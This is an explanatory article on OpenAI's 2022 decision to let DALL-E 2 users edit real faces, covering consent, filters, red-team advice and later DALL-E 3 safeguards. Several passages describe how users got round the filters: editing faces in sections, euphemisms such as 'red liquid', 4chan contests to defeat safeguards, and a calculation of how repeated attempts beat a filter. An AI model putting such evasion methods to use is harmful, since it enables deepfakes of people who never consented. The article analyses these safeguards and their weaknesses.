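# OpenAI's September 2022 decision to let DALL-E 2 users edit photographs of real people's faces

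## How DALL-E 2 handled faces before September 2022

DALL-E 2, made by the San Francisco artificial intelligence company OpenAI, generates pictures from written descriptions and edits pictures that users upload. OpenAI previewed it to a few hundred people in April 2022 and let in many more over the summer. On 19 September 2022 the company told users that they could again upload and edit photographs containing realistic faces, which the system had automatically rejected since 21 June. The block was one of several rules about faces that OpenAI tried during the year.

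OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and became known for GPT-3, a program that writes text. It then tried to combine language with vision, using millions of captioned images from the internet, according to The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022). This led to the first DALL-E, announced in January 2021, which was good at producing images of anthropomorphic animals and avocado-shaped chairs. Fortune (2022) described its pictures as cartoonish, often on a plain background, whereas DALL-E 2 could produce photo-quality images with realistic shadows and reflections. DALL-E 2's images were also larger, at 1,024 pixels a side instead of 256, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. OpenAI's own figures, published in *DALL·E 2*, show that evaluators comparing the two systems preferred the newer one for photorealism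 88.8% of the time.

Photorealism made faces a problem because a realistic image can work as a deepfake, which a cartoon rarely can. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that falsely shows a person doing or saying something. Experts had first worried about deepfakes in politics, but Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told the Post that people had mainly used the technology to victimise women by making pornography of them without their consent.

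### What the system could do with a photograph

Two of DALL-E 2's tools worked on both uploaded images and ones the system had generated, and they treated faces quite differently. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists them as Edit, which changes an image according to a written description, and Variations, which produces new images "inspired by the original".

Edit uses inpainting, in which the user marks part of the image and describes what should be there, and the model redraws only that part. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's method for doing this in an earlier system, whose architecture OpenAI later adapted for DALL-E 2. Both systems are diffusion models. In training, the developers add random noise to images in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. To make a new picture,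 the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the text to guide each step.

The simple way to inpaint with such a model is to generate as usual and, after every step, paste a noisy copy of the original over the part that should not change. Nichol and colleagues found that this sometimes left visible artefacts at the edges, because the model had only a noisy version of the surroundings to work from. So they trained the model to inpaint by erasing random regions of training images and giving it what remained, along with a mask showing which pixels were missing. The trained model could fill a gap in the style and lighting of the rest of the picture, adding shadows and reflections where necessary. Their examples include a man with red hair and a man in a white hat.

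If the user marks the clothes or the background in a photograph of a person, the face stays as the camera recorded it.

A variation keeps none of the original pixels. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on DALL-E 2, describes the procedure. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that captures what CLIP recognises in it. A second model, the decoder, then draws a new image from that list. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million values, so the embedding is a much smaller summary.

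Ramesh and colleagues represent an image as a pair (z, x_T), where z is the CLIP embedding and x_T holds the residual information that the decoder needs to rebuild the picture. The amount of detail lost depends partly on a setting called η, which controls how much randomness the decoder uses. With η = 0 the decoder reconstructs the original. As η rises, it produces variations that keep what CLIP captured but differ in the details it missed. In one example, variations of a painting kept the clock and the surreal style while lesser details changed. In a portrait, the hair, pose and rough age would probably survive better than the exact features, so the new face would resemble the original but not match it.

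Inpainting and variations therefore carry different risks. Inpainting suits someone who wants to defame a particular person, since the victim's real face makes the image convincing and only the surroundings need to be false. *Imagen Editor and EditBench*, a Google paper from later in 2022, treats this as a danger that generating images from text alone does not present, and gives the example of adding a controlled substance to a photograph of a political figure. Google watermarked its images and refrained from generating photorealistic faces. Variations are harder to use for defamation because the user cannot describe a compromising scene, and people who know the subject may notice that the face is off. Strangers may not, though, and a close lookalike can be enough to embarrass someone.

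OpenAI had known that inpainting could be misused since at least December 2021. Nichol and colleagues warned that releasing GLIDE without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing deepfakes. They released only a small version, and removed images of people from its training data. When they tested it with adversarial prompts, they found no case in which it produced a recognisable human. But they conceded that it could still inpaint, and that the potential for misusing this ability needed further study. Even a model that cannot generate people can change the surroundings of a person in a photograph supplied by the user.

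OpenAI kept images of people in DALL-E 2's training data but removed the most explicit sexual and violent material. It also used what it calls "advanced techniques" to prevent the model from generating photorealistic images of real individuals' faces. Such measures affect the faces the model generates, but they do little about a face in an uploaded photograph that inpainting leaves unchanged.

### The red team's advice

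In February 2022, two months before the preview, OpenAI invited a red team of outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2 and ways to misuse it. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) and WIRED both put the team at 23 members, while the Post put it at about 25. OpenAI published the findings in a system card, a document by Pamela Mishkin and four co-authors that describes the model's risks and the safeguards applied.

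The card warned that without enough guardrails such models could produce "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content", according to a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It also called the potential for targeted harassment, bullying and exploitation a "principal area of concern", the Post reported. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an academic survey that draws on the card, puts misuse first among the risks and calls it especially troubling when combined with inpainting, which can add objects to real scenes or erase them.

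Press accounts differ slightly on what the red team recommended. WIRED reported that a number of red team members advised OpenAI to release DALL-E 2 without the ability to generate faces. The Post reported that the team recommended removing the ability to generate photorealistic faces and the ability to upload them. Both accounts could be true if some members cared mostly about generation and the written recommendation went further. If the Post is right, OpenAI's own reviewers had advised against face uploads months before the company first blocked them and later allowed them again.

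OpenAI did take one of the team's main suggestions and restricted the first release to trusted users. Vox put the initial group at about 400 employees, board members and hand-picked academics and creatives, none of whom could use the system commercially.

OpenAI made its own decision to keep face generation in DALL-E 2. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told the Post that removing the feature would have prevented the company from working out how to offer it safely. Sam Altman, the chief executive, likewise said the aim was to learn to "do faces safely". This reflected a broader view at the company that it had to discover risks through use. "You have to learn from contact with reality," Altman said. Miles Brundage, the head of policy research, made the same case to Vox, but added that some researchers were keen to release the system because "others were catching up".

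Murati's explanation covered only generated faces, and for those it is reasonable. An invented face exposes no particular person while the developer experiments, although it can still mislead viewers or repeat a stereotype. The same argument is harder to make for uploads, because the people in the photographs may never have heard of DALL-E 2, and they are the ones harmed if an experiment goes wrong.

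Vox was sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that OpenAI already knew about many of the problems and did not need a launch to find them. Maarten Sap, an AI researcher on the red team, thought that whether OpenAI had acted responsibly was the wrong question. Sap told the Post that legislation was missing. California and Virginia had laws against distributing deepfakes at the time, but no federal law existed.

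### The rules from April to June

One of the two rules on faces that applied to the first users was in the content policy: "Do not upload images of people without their consent." The policy's other bans included sexual and political images, deception, and harassment, which it defined as "mocking, threatening, or bullying an individual". *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* (rendo1 and luc, 2022), which was begun without access to the system, reproduced these bans for other users and took the upload rule to forbid changing a picture of any person. That is stricter than the rule itself, which let a user upload a friend's photograph if the user first obtained the friend's agreement.

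The second rule was a request that early users not "share photorealistic generations that include faces", as Jang (2022) put it in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, posted on OpenAI's site on 18 May. Jang gave bias as the reason. DALL-E 2 tended to reproduce stereotypes (the system card's examples included lawyers who were all white men), and OpenAI wanted time to address this before such pictures spread. According to The Post, the request also had the benefit of limiting the circulation of inauthentic images. By 18 May users had made over three million images, and OpenAI was about to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. Jang considered the request effective and said that it would continue.

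During this period, DALL-E 2 could make realistic faces, and users were allowed to try. OpenAI asked them not to share such pictures, and there would have been little point in asking if the system refused to make them. Murati's explanation of why OpenAI had left face generation in also suggests that the feature was available. Accounts of the period often get this wrong. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reported in June that the company had previously blocked the feature for security reasons.

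### The notice of 21 June

The request lasted about five weeks after Jang's post. On 21 June OpenAI sent testers a notice, *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, which allowed them to post photorealistic faces generated by DALL-E on social media. The company also announced two restrictions that would begin later that day. DALL-E 2 would reject uploaded images containing realistic faces, and it would reject attempts to create recognisable depictions of any public figure, including celebrities. Previously, the second restriction had covered only prominent politicians.

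OpenAI presented both restrictions as ways to reduce the risk of deceptive content. Without them, once testers could post realistic faces, viewers would have had no easy way to tell an invented person from an edited photograph of a real one. If the system refused both photographs of faces and requests for famous people, most of the faces it produced would not belong to real people. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* described the upload block as a way to stop users from generating faces similar to a real one. The block also prevented inpainting around a real face, the more dangerous use, because it acted before the user could reach either tool.

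The notice does not mention bias, the reason for the original request. OpenAI allowed sharing before July, when it introduced its technique for reducing bias by making generated people more diverse. Murati told the Post that OpenAI made the decision partly because it was confident it could step in if something went wrong. The terms of service allowed people, including outside contractors, to review users' prompts and uploads.

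The September decision restored an ability that DALL-E 2 users had earlier in the beta. The notice said the system would reject face uploads "starting later today," so it had presumably accepted them until then. The consent rule also suggests this, since it set a condition on uploading pictures of people rather than prohibiting it. The Decoder, reporting the September change, noted that the feature had been available earlier in the beta before OpenAI removed it.

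The block was much blunter than the consent rule it supplemented, because it refused photographs whether or not their subjects had agreed, including a user's own portrait. On OpenAI's forum, where testers discussed the *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, one called it "good and reasonable" and asked about dead public figures such as Napoleon and Elvis. One objection was that images of people have plenty of benign uses and that abuse lies in intent and context. Another was that competitors would undercut the whole "responsible AI" movement, so OpenAI would do better to improve its detection of abuse.

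### The block in the July safety posts

In a July post on bias and safety, OpenAI listed the upload block among the steps it had taken during the preview, along with more accurate content filters (the software that rejects prompts and uploads that break the policy) and better monitoring by machines and staff. The company wrote that these improvements had "helped us gain confidence in the ability to invite more users".

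On 20 July 2022, OpenAI moved DALL-E 2 from research preview to beta and began inviting one million people from the waitlist. Users gained commercial rights to their images and could buy additional credits. In its announcement, OpenAI advertised Edit as a tool for making realistic changes to uploaded pictures. Under the heading "Curbing misuse", it listed the rejection of uploads containing realistic faces as a protection against deceptive content. Uploads of faces were still blocked when most of the new users first tried the system.

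## The September 2022 decision and the objections to it

OpenAI lifted the upload block on 19 September 2022 and announced the change in an email to DALL-E 2's users, who by then numbered more than a million. "You can now upload and edit photos with faces," OpenAI wrote, as quoted by the technology site Beebom. TechCrunch, a technology news site, spotted the email, and Gizmodo and several other outlets also quoted from it.

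The change applied to both Edit and Variations, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s image generator DALL-E can now edit human faces*.

OpenAI said many users had told it that they "miss using DALL-E to dream up outfits and hairstyles on yourselves" and to edit the backgrounds of family photographs. It also cited a reconstructive surgeon who had been using the system to help patients picture their results, and filmmakers who wanted to edit images of scenes with people in them to speed up their work. The word "miss" fits the other evidence that OpenAI was restoring a feature. In an NPR report from July, Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), DALL-E's product manager, Jang, had already talked about surgeons showing patients what their bodies might look like after an operation.

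OpenAI kept the consent rule and the ban on uploading pictures to which the user had no legal rights. A user could comply with one and still break the other. Someone who photographs a stranger in the street usually owns the rights to the picture but does not have the stranger's consent. Someone who uploads a studio portrait of themselves consents, but the photographer may own the rights.

### The safety claims

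OpenAI told users that improvements in its safety system let it support these uses "while minimizing the potential of harm from deepfakes". *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images* (2022) quotes the company as saying that it had made its filters "more robust at rejecting attempts to generate sexual, political, and violent content" and had built "new detection and response techniques to stop misuse". OpenAI said it was "also working to reduce" false flags, which are innocent requests that the filters reject by mistake. The Decoder reported that the number of false flags had fallen, which is more than OpenAI claimed.

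It is hard to strengthen a filter and reduce false flags at the same time. Suppose a filter scores each request by how likely it is to break the policy and rejects everything above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more banned requests, but it also rejects more innocent ones. To improve on both counts, the developer needs a filter that is better at telling the two apart. OpenAI's *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, a help page written while the company was expanding access, says the filter was built "to err on the side of caution" and would occasionally flag innocent prompts, and that staff reviewed automatic suspensions by hand.

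OpenAI gave no test results for its September claims in the passages that the press quoted. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), published nine days later, repeated the claims about filters and detection in nearly the same words, again without test results. Useful figures would have included the share of prohibited edits that the new filters caught, compared with the old ones, and the share of ordinary edits that the new filters refused. Without such figures, outsiders could not tell how much the filters had improved or how well they worked on photographs of real people.

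### Why OpenAI acted in September

OpenAI said it restored the feature because users wanted it back and better safeguards now made this possible. Reporters offered competition as another reason, but it does not appear in the quoted parts of the email.

They were mostly thinking of Stable Diffusion, a competing image generator that Stability AI released to the public on 22 August, four weeks before the email. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, described it as similar to DALL-E except that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, where it could check what users typed and uploaded.

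Stability AI's safeguards were easy to avoid. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and the software included a safety classifier by default. Users could adjust or disable the classifier, as Casper, Christoffersen and Yew pointed out in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. The model had also leaked onto the message board 4chan, and people had used it to make nude images of celebrities, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022).

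Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said in KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'* that it took about an hour to get a copy of Stable Diffusion running. He described it as having "zero guardrails", which overlooks its classifier but is nearly true for anyone willing to disable the classifier by changing a setting.

The Verge wrote that such rivals had "outflanked" OpenAI. Creative Bloq, a design site, thought that the rivals' looser rules, along with users' demands, were "probably another big influence" on the decision. Verdict, a business technology site, also placed the "controversial move" in the context of growing competition. The Verge and Creative Bloq were giving their own interpretations and cited no one at OpenAI for them.

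An interview with Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, is some evidence that the company changed its policy quickly. Ahmad told KQED that OpenAI had made a concerted effort to keep out uploads of people to combat misinformation, and that they were "not something we wanted to allow". KQED published the edited interview on 26 September, a week after the email, but Ahmad described the block as still in force, so the interview presumably took place before OpenAI lifted it. Farid discussed Stable Diffusion's release in the same programme, so it was probably recorded in late August or September. If so, OpenAI's policy staff were publicly defending the block at most a few weeks before the company dropped it. Ahmad may only have been describing the current rule, and a policy researcher would not necessarily announce a change in advance. Still, nothing in the published interview suggests that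 better filters were about to make the block unnecessary.

The explanations are compatible. Demand could explain why OpenAI brought back face editing, and competition could explain why it did so in September, when people who wanted to edit faces could use other tools. The timing alone is weak evidence for competition, though, because OpenAI was also expanding DALL-E in other ways. It had recently added Outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its original frame, and was about to end the waitlist. The claim about safeguards is the hardest to assess because OpenAI published little about them.

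The decision's effect also depended on competing tools. Farid argued that OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore" once a tool without them is available, because "it's the lowest common denominator that matters". This is a good argument about determined abusers, who will use whatever tool has the fewest rules, but it is weaker for casual ones. An office worker who wants to embarrass a colleague may not own a suitable graphics card or know how to install a model, but can easily open a website. Stability AI narrowed this gap by running a website, DreamStudio, where people could try Stable Diffusion.

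### Consent

The objection about consent was the hardest for OpenAI to address with better filters. The Verge called OpenAI's consent rule "essentially impossible to proactively enforce with its current access model".

Suppose that Ana lets a friend upload a holiday photograph of her and change the background. A former colleague copies the same file from her social media page and, without asking her, uploads it with the same instruction. A filter that examines only the image and the text receives the same input both times, so it can only accept both, as DALL-E 2 could after 19 September, or reject both, as the June block did. Making the filter more accurate does not help, because the photograph does not show whether Ana agreed.

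The Verge's qualification about the access model matters here because OpenAI could have collected information from outside the image, for instance by asking users to take a live selfie and comparing it with the upload. This check would have required collecting biometric data. It would have worked for people who wanted to try hairstyles on themselves but not for family photographs, where OpenAI would have had to contact everyone in the picture.

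OpenAI responded by keeping the rule and relying on users to follow it. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* said it was unclear how the company would enforce this. Well-meaning users can still follow the rule, and OpenAI can cite it when closing an account after a complaint. But before complaining, the person in the photograph has to find the picture and work out that DALL-E 2 made it, and by then other people may have seen it.

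Well-meaning users could also break the consent rule without noticing, even in the uses OpenAI was promoting. A family photograph may include a cousin who was never asked, or a child too young to agree. A patient's consent to surgery does not cover the surgeon sending a picture of their face to an AI company.

### Edits that look harmless

OpenAI responded to fears of deepfakes by saying that its filters would reject sexual, violent and political material. The Verge agreed that the company should be able to block explicit images easily, but warned that no filter is perfect and that some harmful uses may be "more subtle than nonconsensual pornography".

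A filter can miss a deepfake because it checks what a picture shows, while the deception depends on what people believe about the picture. For example, someone could take a photograph of a colleague who is off sick and replace the living room behind them with a beach. Neither the prompt nor the result contains anything objectionable, and OpenAI intended people to be able to make such edits to their own photographs. The edit becomes harmful when the user sends it to the colleague's employer. Similarly, removing the headscarf from a photograph of a woman who always wears one in public could humiliate her, although the new picture would look like an ordinary portrait. A neutral picture of someone in a crowd can also become political deception when a caption falsely places the crowd at a particular rally.

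OpenAI had new detection and response techniques for cases that got past the filters, but the quoted parts of the email do not describe them. The system it reported on in May flagged images that might break the policy and sent them to human reviewers, and users with confirmed violations lost their accounts. If the September techniques were similar, they would have been better at catching obvious or repeated abuse than a single plausible edit, because a reviewer who sees a photo of someone on a beach cannot know that the person was supposed to be at home in bed.

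Farid asked more broadly whether such tools are worth having. Synthetic media is fun and creative, Farid told KQED, "But are those outweighed by the downsides, and if so, by how much?" Farid was talking about the whole field rather than DALL-E, praised OpenAI's thoughtfulness, and admitted to seeing more of the downside than most people do. One of Farid's main worries was the "liar's dividend," in which people can dismiss real evidence against them because any picture could be fake. That harm does not require anyone to misuse DALL-E 2, since the excuse becomes believable as soon as realistic editing is common. In *Text-To-Image AI*, a December 2022 essay in Discover Magazine, Farid urged technologists to weigh the upsides and downsides of their work and prepare for predictable harms.

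In the email, OpenAI called the uses it had in mind "delightful and important", but the quoted passages do not compare them with the harms. Jang gave a fuller answer in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written in 2025 for the launch of a later OpenAI image generator. Jang argued that it is a mistake to require that everyday benefits be justified against hypothetical worst cases, and that people rarely consider what is lost when a company holds a feature back.

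Jang's argument has some merit because the June block took something useful away from people who were editing pictures of themselves. But it is weaker for photographs of other people, who bear the risk without sharing the benefit. Neither Jang nor Farid quantified the benefit or the risk.

### What journalists found when they tried it

The first results people posted were mostly playful. Creative Bloq reported that users had turned themselves into samurai warriors and wrestlers, and Gizmodo reproduced one user's picture of themselves as a professional wrestler taking a bath.

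In a test closer to what critics feared, The Washington Post uploaded photographs of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. It was able to edit both, even though OpenAI had restricted depictions of public figures in June.

In a small test, Beebom found that part of this restriction still worked. When its writer typed the names of random celebrities, the filters blocked the requests. But Beebom found nothing that seemed to prevent users from uploading pictures of people who had not consented. The writer also uploaded a self-portrait with the eyes covered, asked DALL-E 2 to edit the face and clothes, and found the results "surprisingly reliable".

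The two tests suggest that DALL-E 2 was checking requests for famous names but not reliably stopping famous faces in uploads. A user who was refused a picture of Musk could start from a photograph instead. Both tests were small. Beebom did not report how many names it tried, and the Post's two successes do not show that the system would accept photographs of every public figure or would have made a damaging edit. OpenAI could have closed this gap by comparing uploads with a database of well-known faces, but that would not have protected private individuals.

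Many people had already got around the block by editing faces in sections so that the system would not detect them, according to Creative Bloq. Michigan Public reported in July that users had found similar ways around other rules, such as asking for "red liquid" when the filters blocked requests for blood. Still, the block made it harder to edit a real face until OpenAI lifted it on 19 September. Following the red team's advice against face uploads, as the Post described it, would have kept that obstacle in place.

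### A rough estimate of scale

OpenAI ended the waitlist on 28 September, according to NAB Amplify, and let anyone sign up. OpenAI said more than 1.5 million people were by then making over two million images a day. At that scale, even a very low rate of abuse produces many cases.

OpenAI had published some figures on abuse in May. Jang reported that the company had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of the content policy, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those. Multiplying the two gives the share of images with a confirmed violation:

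0.05% × 30% = 0.015%

Applied to two million images a day, this comes to:

2,000,000 × 0.00015 = 300

If the May rates had still held in late September and applied to every image, reviewers would have had up to 1,000 flagged images to check each day and would have confirmed up to 300 violations.

This estimate is only illustrative, and the true number could be higher or lower. The May figures come from a much smaller group, which OpenAI had mostly picked for being trustworthy, and they predate both the June block and its removal. Members of the public may have behaved worse, but OpenAI's filters may also have improved. The figures also cover only images that users downloaded or shared, whereas the two million includes every image they generated. If users downloaded or shared one image in four, the estimate would fall to 75 a day.

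The count also includes every kind of violation, many of which may have had nothing to do with faces, and omits any that OpenAI failed to detect. OpenAI would often have missed uploads of people who had not agreed, since a reviewer looking at Ana's holiday photograph would have had no reason to flag it.

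## What happened with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, late 2022 to 2024

OpenAI and its critics both wrote about misuse of DALL-E 2 after September 2022, but neither recorded a case of someone using it to make a harmful edit of a real person's photograph. In its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had not seen "any evidence of large-scale misuse" of DALL-E 2 for misinformation or disinformation. That statement does not cover harassment, pornography, or small-scale misuse such as sending a faked picture to one person's employer.

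The critics Casper, Christoffersen and Yew published their essay on Stable Diffusion within months of OpenAI lifting the upload block. They knew of no clear success in getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive content. They had seen Reddit posts by people who tried to make pornography with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", failed, and often lost their accounts. This is decent evidence that the filters worked against typed requests for sexual images. It is much weaker evidence about photographs, because users had been able to upload faces again for only a short time. It is also weak evidence about edits that look harmless, which a victim would struggle to trace to DALL-E 2.

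### Blame for the imitators

Despite this record, Casper and colleagues held OpenAI partly responsible for harm people did with other companies' image generators. They credited OpenAI with ten precautions, including filters on prompts and images, a waiting list, and bans for users who entered too many suspicious prompts. But they argued that OpenAI had undone this work by showing that such a system was possible and publishing many details of its method. A working example makes it easier to raise money for a copy, even if its developer keeps the details secret. Stable Diffusion followed in less than five months. Its makers confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration, and its users did not have to accept OpenAI's rules.

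The essay also faults OpenAI for not planning for this. Other developers had already copied GPT-3, yet OpenAI's report on DALL-E 2's risks contained only a passing remark that the system might accelerate both good and bad uses of image generation.

Face editing was central to the harm the essay describes. The essay expresses particular concern about inpainting and about DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model what someone looks like from three to five pictures. People could use both with Stable Diffusion without a filter.

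A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, replied, "If OpenAI decides not to work on it, someone else will." The commenter also complained that the essay did not quantify the harm, and compared its reasoning to rejecting film in the 1910s because it could carry propaganda. Another commenter wanted laws against uses such as deepfake pornography instead of limits on the technology. The authors agreed that generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". They argued that a delay would give regulation and safety research a better chance of keeping up.

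The essay's argument depends heavily on how long the delay would have been, which the essay does not estimate. A few months would have made little difference to lawmakers, but several years might have made a lot. The argument is also about building and publicising DALL-E 2 at all. If that argument is right, OpenAI would share the blame for deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion even if it had never allowed another face upload, so the argument is not much help in judging the September decision.

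### The release to outside developers

On 3 November 2022, OpenAI let outside developers build DALL-E 2 into their own products through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. By then more than three million people were making over four million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Both figures had roughly doubled since late September.

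The announcement does not mention faces, but developers could almost certainly upload photographs of them. Luke Miller, the product manager, told VentureBeat that the API could edit part of an image and produce variations as well as generate new pictures. Mixtiles, one of the first customers, prints photographs on wall tiles and planned to let people upload and alter family portraits. Its co-founder Eytan Levit suggested turning a picture of a child into the child's favourite superhero. Although this was only a plan, a launch partner would be unlikely to have described it to a reporter if the API rejected faces. TechCrunch's *Now anyone can build apps that use DALL-E 2 to generate images* also reported that OpenAI had already restored face editing and was changing little in its policies.

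TechCrunch also wrote that OpenAI was "continuing to block" uploads of people without their consent, using automated and human monitoring. "Forbid" would have been more accurate, since OpenAI had described no way of detecting whether someone had agreed. Miller's examples of uploads that the system would reject were hate symbols and gore, which a filter can detect in the image. The API also made consent harder to check by putting another company between OpenAI and the user. If a parent uploaded a child's portrait to Mixtiles, OpenAI would have no direct contact with either the parent or the child.

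During the beta, OpenAI had put a watermark on DALL-E 2's images to show where they came from, but it made the mark optional for developers. Miller said that OpenAI encouraged developers to disclose that images were AI-generated. If they did not, the change could have hidden abuse, because someone who found a fake picture of themselves had one less clue to its origin.

### What OpenAI claimed about real faces

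OpenAI claimed on its DALL-E 2 product page that it had used "advanced techniques to prevent photorealistic generations of real individuals' faces". The claim was still online in January 2023, four months after OpenAI let users upload faces again, and in November 2026. On the same page, OpenAI advertised realistic edits to existing images and variations of them.

OpenAI's July 2022 beta announcement helps explain the claim. It listed the upload block and the "advanced techniques" as separate measures, so OpenAI could drop the block and keep the techniques. Editing the background of a portrait is also consistent with the claim, because inpainting the background leaves the face unchanged.

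Variations are harder to reconcile with the claim, because the model redraws the face. The claim holds only if a lookalike does not count as that person's face, or if "prevent" means "make less likely". Editing part of a face raises a similar problem. OpenAI did not explain its techniques on the page, and a reader could easily have concluded that DALL-E 2 would not work on real people's faces at all. However, The Washington Post had used it to edit photographs of Zuckerberg and Musk.

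### DALL-E 3 and typed names

OpenAI built its next image generator, DALL-E 3, into its chatbot ChatGPT in October 2023. A user typed a request, the language model GPT-4 turned it into a detailed prompt, and DALL-E 3 generated the image from that prompt.

DALL-E 3 does not appear to have accepted uploaded photographs at launch. Its system card describes text as the model's only input, and OpenAI's developer reference page *Create image variation* lists DALL-E 2 as the default model. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *DALLE-3 API Takes Images as Inputs or Not?*, one user guessed that the company wanted to stop people from cloning a person such as Donald Trump. DALL-E 2 remained available to developers alongside DALL-E 3 until OpenAI retired both from the API in May 2026.

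An image model can draw a named person only if it has learned what they look like from its training images, so this works mainly for famous people. If Ana's former colleague typed her name, DALL-E 3 would draw a stranger. Editing an uploaded photograph requires no such knowledge and works as well on Ana as on a film star. A filter can also search a prompt for names, but a photograph of Ana does not show whether she agreed to the edit. By taking only text, DALL-E 3 avoided most of the consent problem with private individuals and left OpenAI with the more manageable problem of public figures.

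One of OpenAI's test prompts asked for the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. OpenAI had several chances to stop such a request:

1. ChatGPT could refuse it.
2. Classifiers checked the user's messages for violations, and blocklists searched for forbidden terms, including the names of certain public figures.
3. ChatGPT rewrote the prompt and removed the name, so that Kim became "a political leader".
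4. After DALL-E 3 had drawn the picture, an output classifier checked it for public figures and could withhold it.

The last check was necessary because removing a name from a prompt does not always keep the person out of the image. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew public figures without being given a name, for instance when asked for "a famous pop-star". Red teamers also got recognisable figures by typing words that hinted at who they were.

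### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI published test results for DALL-E 3, which it had not done when it announced better filters in September 2022. In an early trial with a small group of users, it analysed more than 100,000 requests and found about 3,500 images of public figures. The system card gives this as "less than 2.6%", but 3,500 is 3.5% of 100,000. The total may have been about 135,000, which would make the percentage right, or OpenAI may have counted images for one figure and requests for the other.

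After the trial, OpenAI expanded the blocklist and added the refusals and the output check for public figures. It then tested the system on 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, asking for public figures. The early version showed a public figure in 2.5% of the resulting images, and the launch version showed none. The early rate is surprisingly low for a model that OpenAI said could "reliably" draw public figures, but the safeguards already in place during the test may have removed many of the names. The true rate for the launch version could still have been as high as about 0.6%, assuming the prompts were typical and each produced one image.

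OpenAI ran a harder test with 500 prompts from the trial that had been likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image system blocked another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one. Roughly one in 50 of the prompts that produced a picture therefore produced a public figure.

The card also describes how OpenAI improved its filter for sexual images. OpenAI had first labelled training images according to whether their prompts were unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures, so many of the labels were wrong. It used a Microsoft image-checking service to correct them. It also pasted small sexual images into harmless ones to train the filter to detect a small sexual detail in an otherwise ordinary picture, and had the filter examine three overlapping sections of each image instead of only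 the centre.

On images from the trial, the share of sexual pictures that the filter caught rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. On a separate test set, the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of sexual pictures caught barely fell. So OpenAI could make a filter both stricter and less prone to false flags, as it said it was trying to do in 2022. The improved filter still missed 14 of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, but the earlier version had caught only one.

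### The Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. One account's posts drew over 27 million views in 19 hours, according to NBC New York. The case is useful evidence about filters, but it did not result from the September 2022 decision. Reporters described people looking for prompts that would get past the safeguards of newer tools, and none traced the images to a photograph edited in DALL-E 2.

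The New York Times reported in *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) that the research firm Graphika had traced the images to a thread on the message board 4chan where users were competing to make lewd pictures of famous women. Users were encouraged to evade the safeguards of DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, and to share what worked. The first sexual image of Swift appeared there on 6 January, 12 days before such images reached X.

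Suspicion fell mainly on Designer, a free Microsoft tool. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that the images came from 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram where people were using Designer to make pictures of celebrities. VentureBeat reported that Designer ran on DALL-E 3, while GeekWire described it as based "in part" on DALL-E 3 technology.

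People in these groups used Designer, but it has not been established that Designer produced the Swift images. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it did, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, but it tightened the tool's safeguards and was still investigating in February. OpenAI said its tools had not made the images, according to The New York Times, but the denial reported in CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* covers only ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. That would leave open the possibility that someone made them with DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's service, so DALL-E 3 is a plausible but unproven source.

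Whichever tool made the images, the 4chan thread shows what filters have to withstand. Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said that its users saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". Persistence alone can beat a fairly good filter. Suppose that a model draws a sexual image each time and a filter catches 93.9% of them, as OpenAI's did in its test. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 11 gets through is:

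1 − 0.939^11 ≈ 50%

Other safeguards in real systems lower the odds, and Microsoft's filters may have performed differently. But people who share successful prompts do not have to start from scratch each time, which raises the odds. Swift should have been among the easier people to protect, since any list of famous names would include hers.

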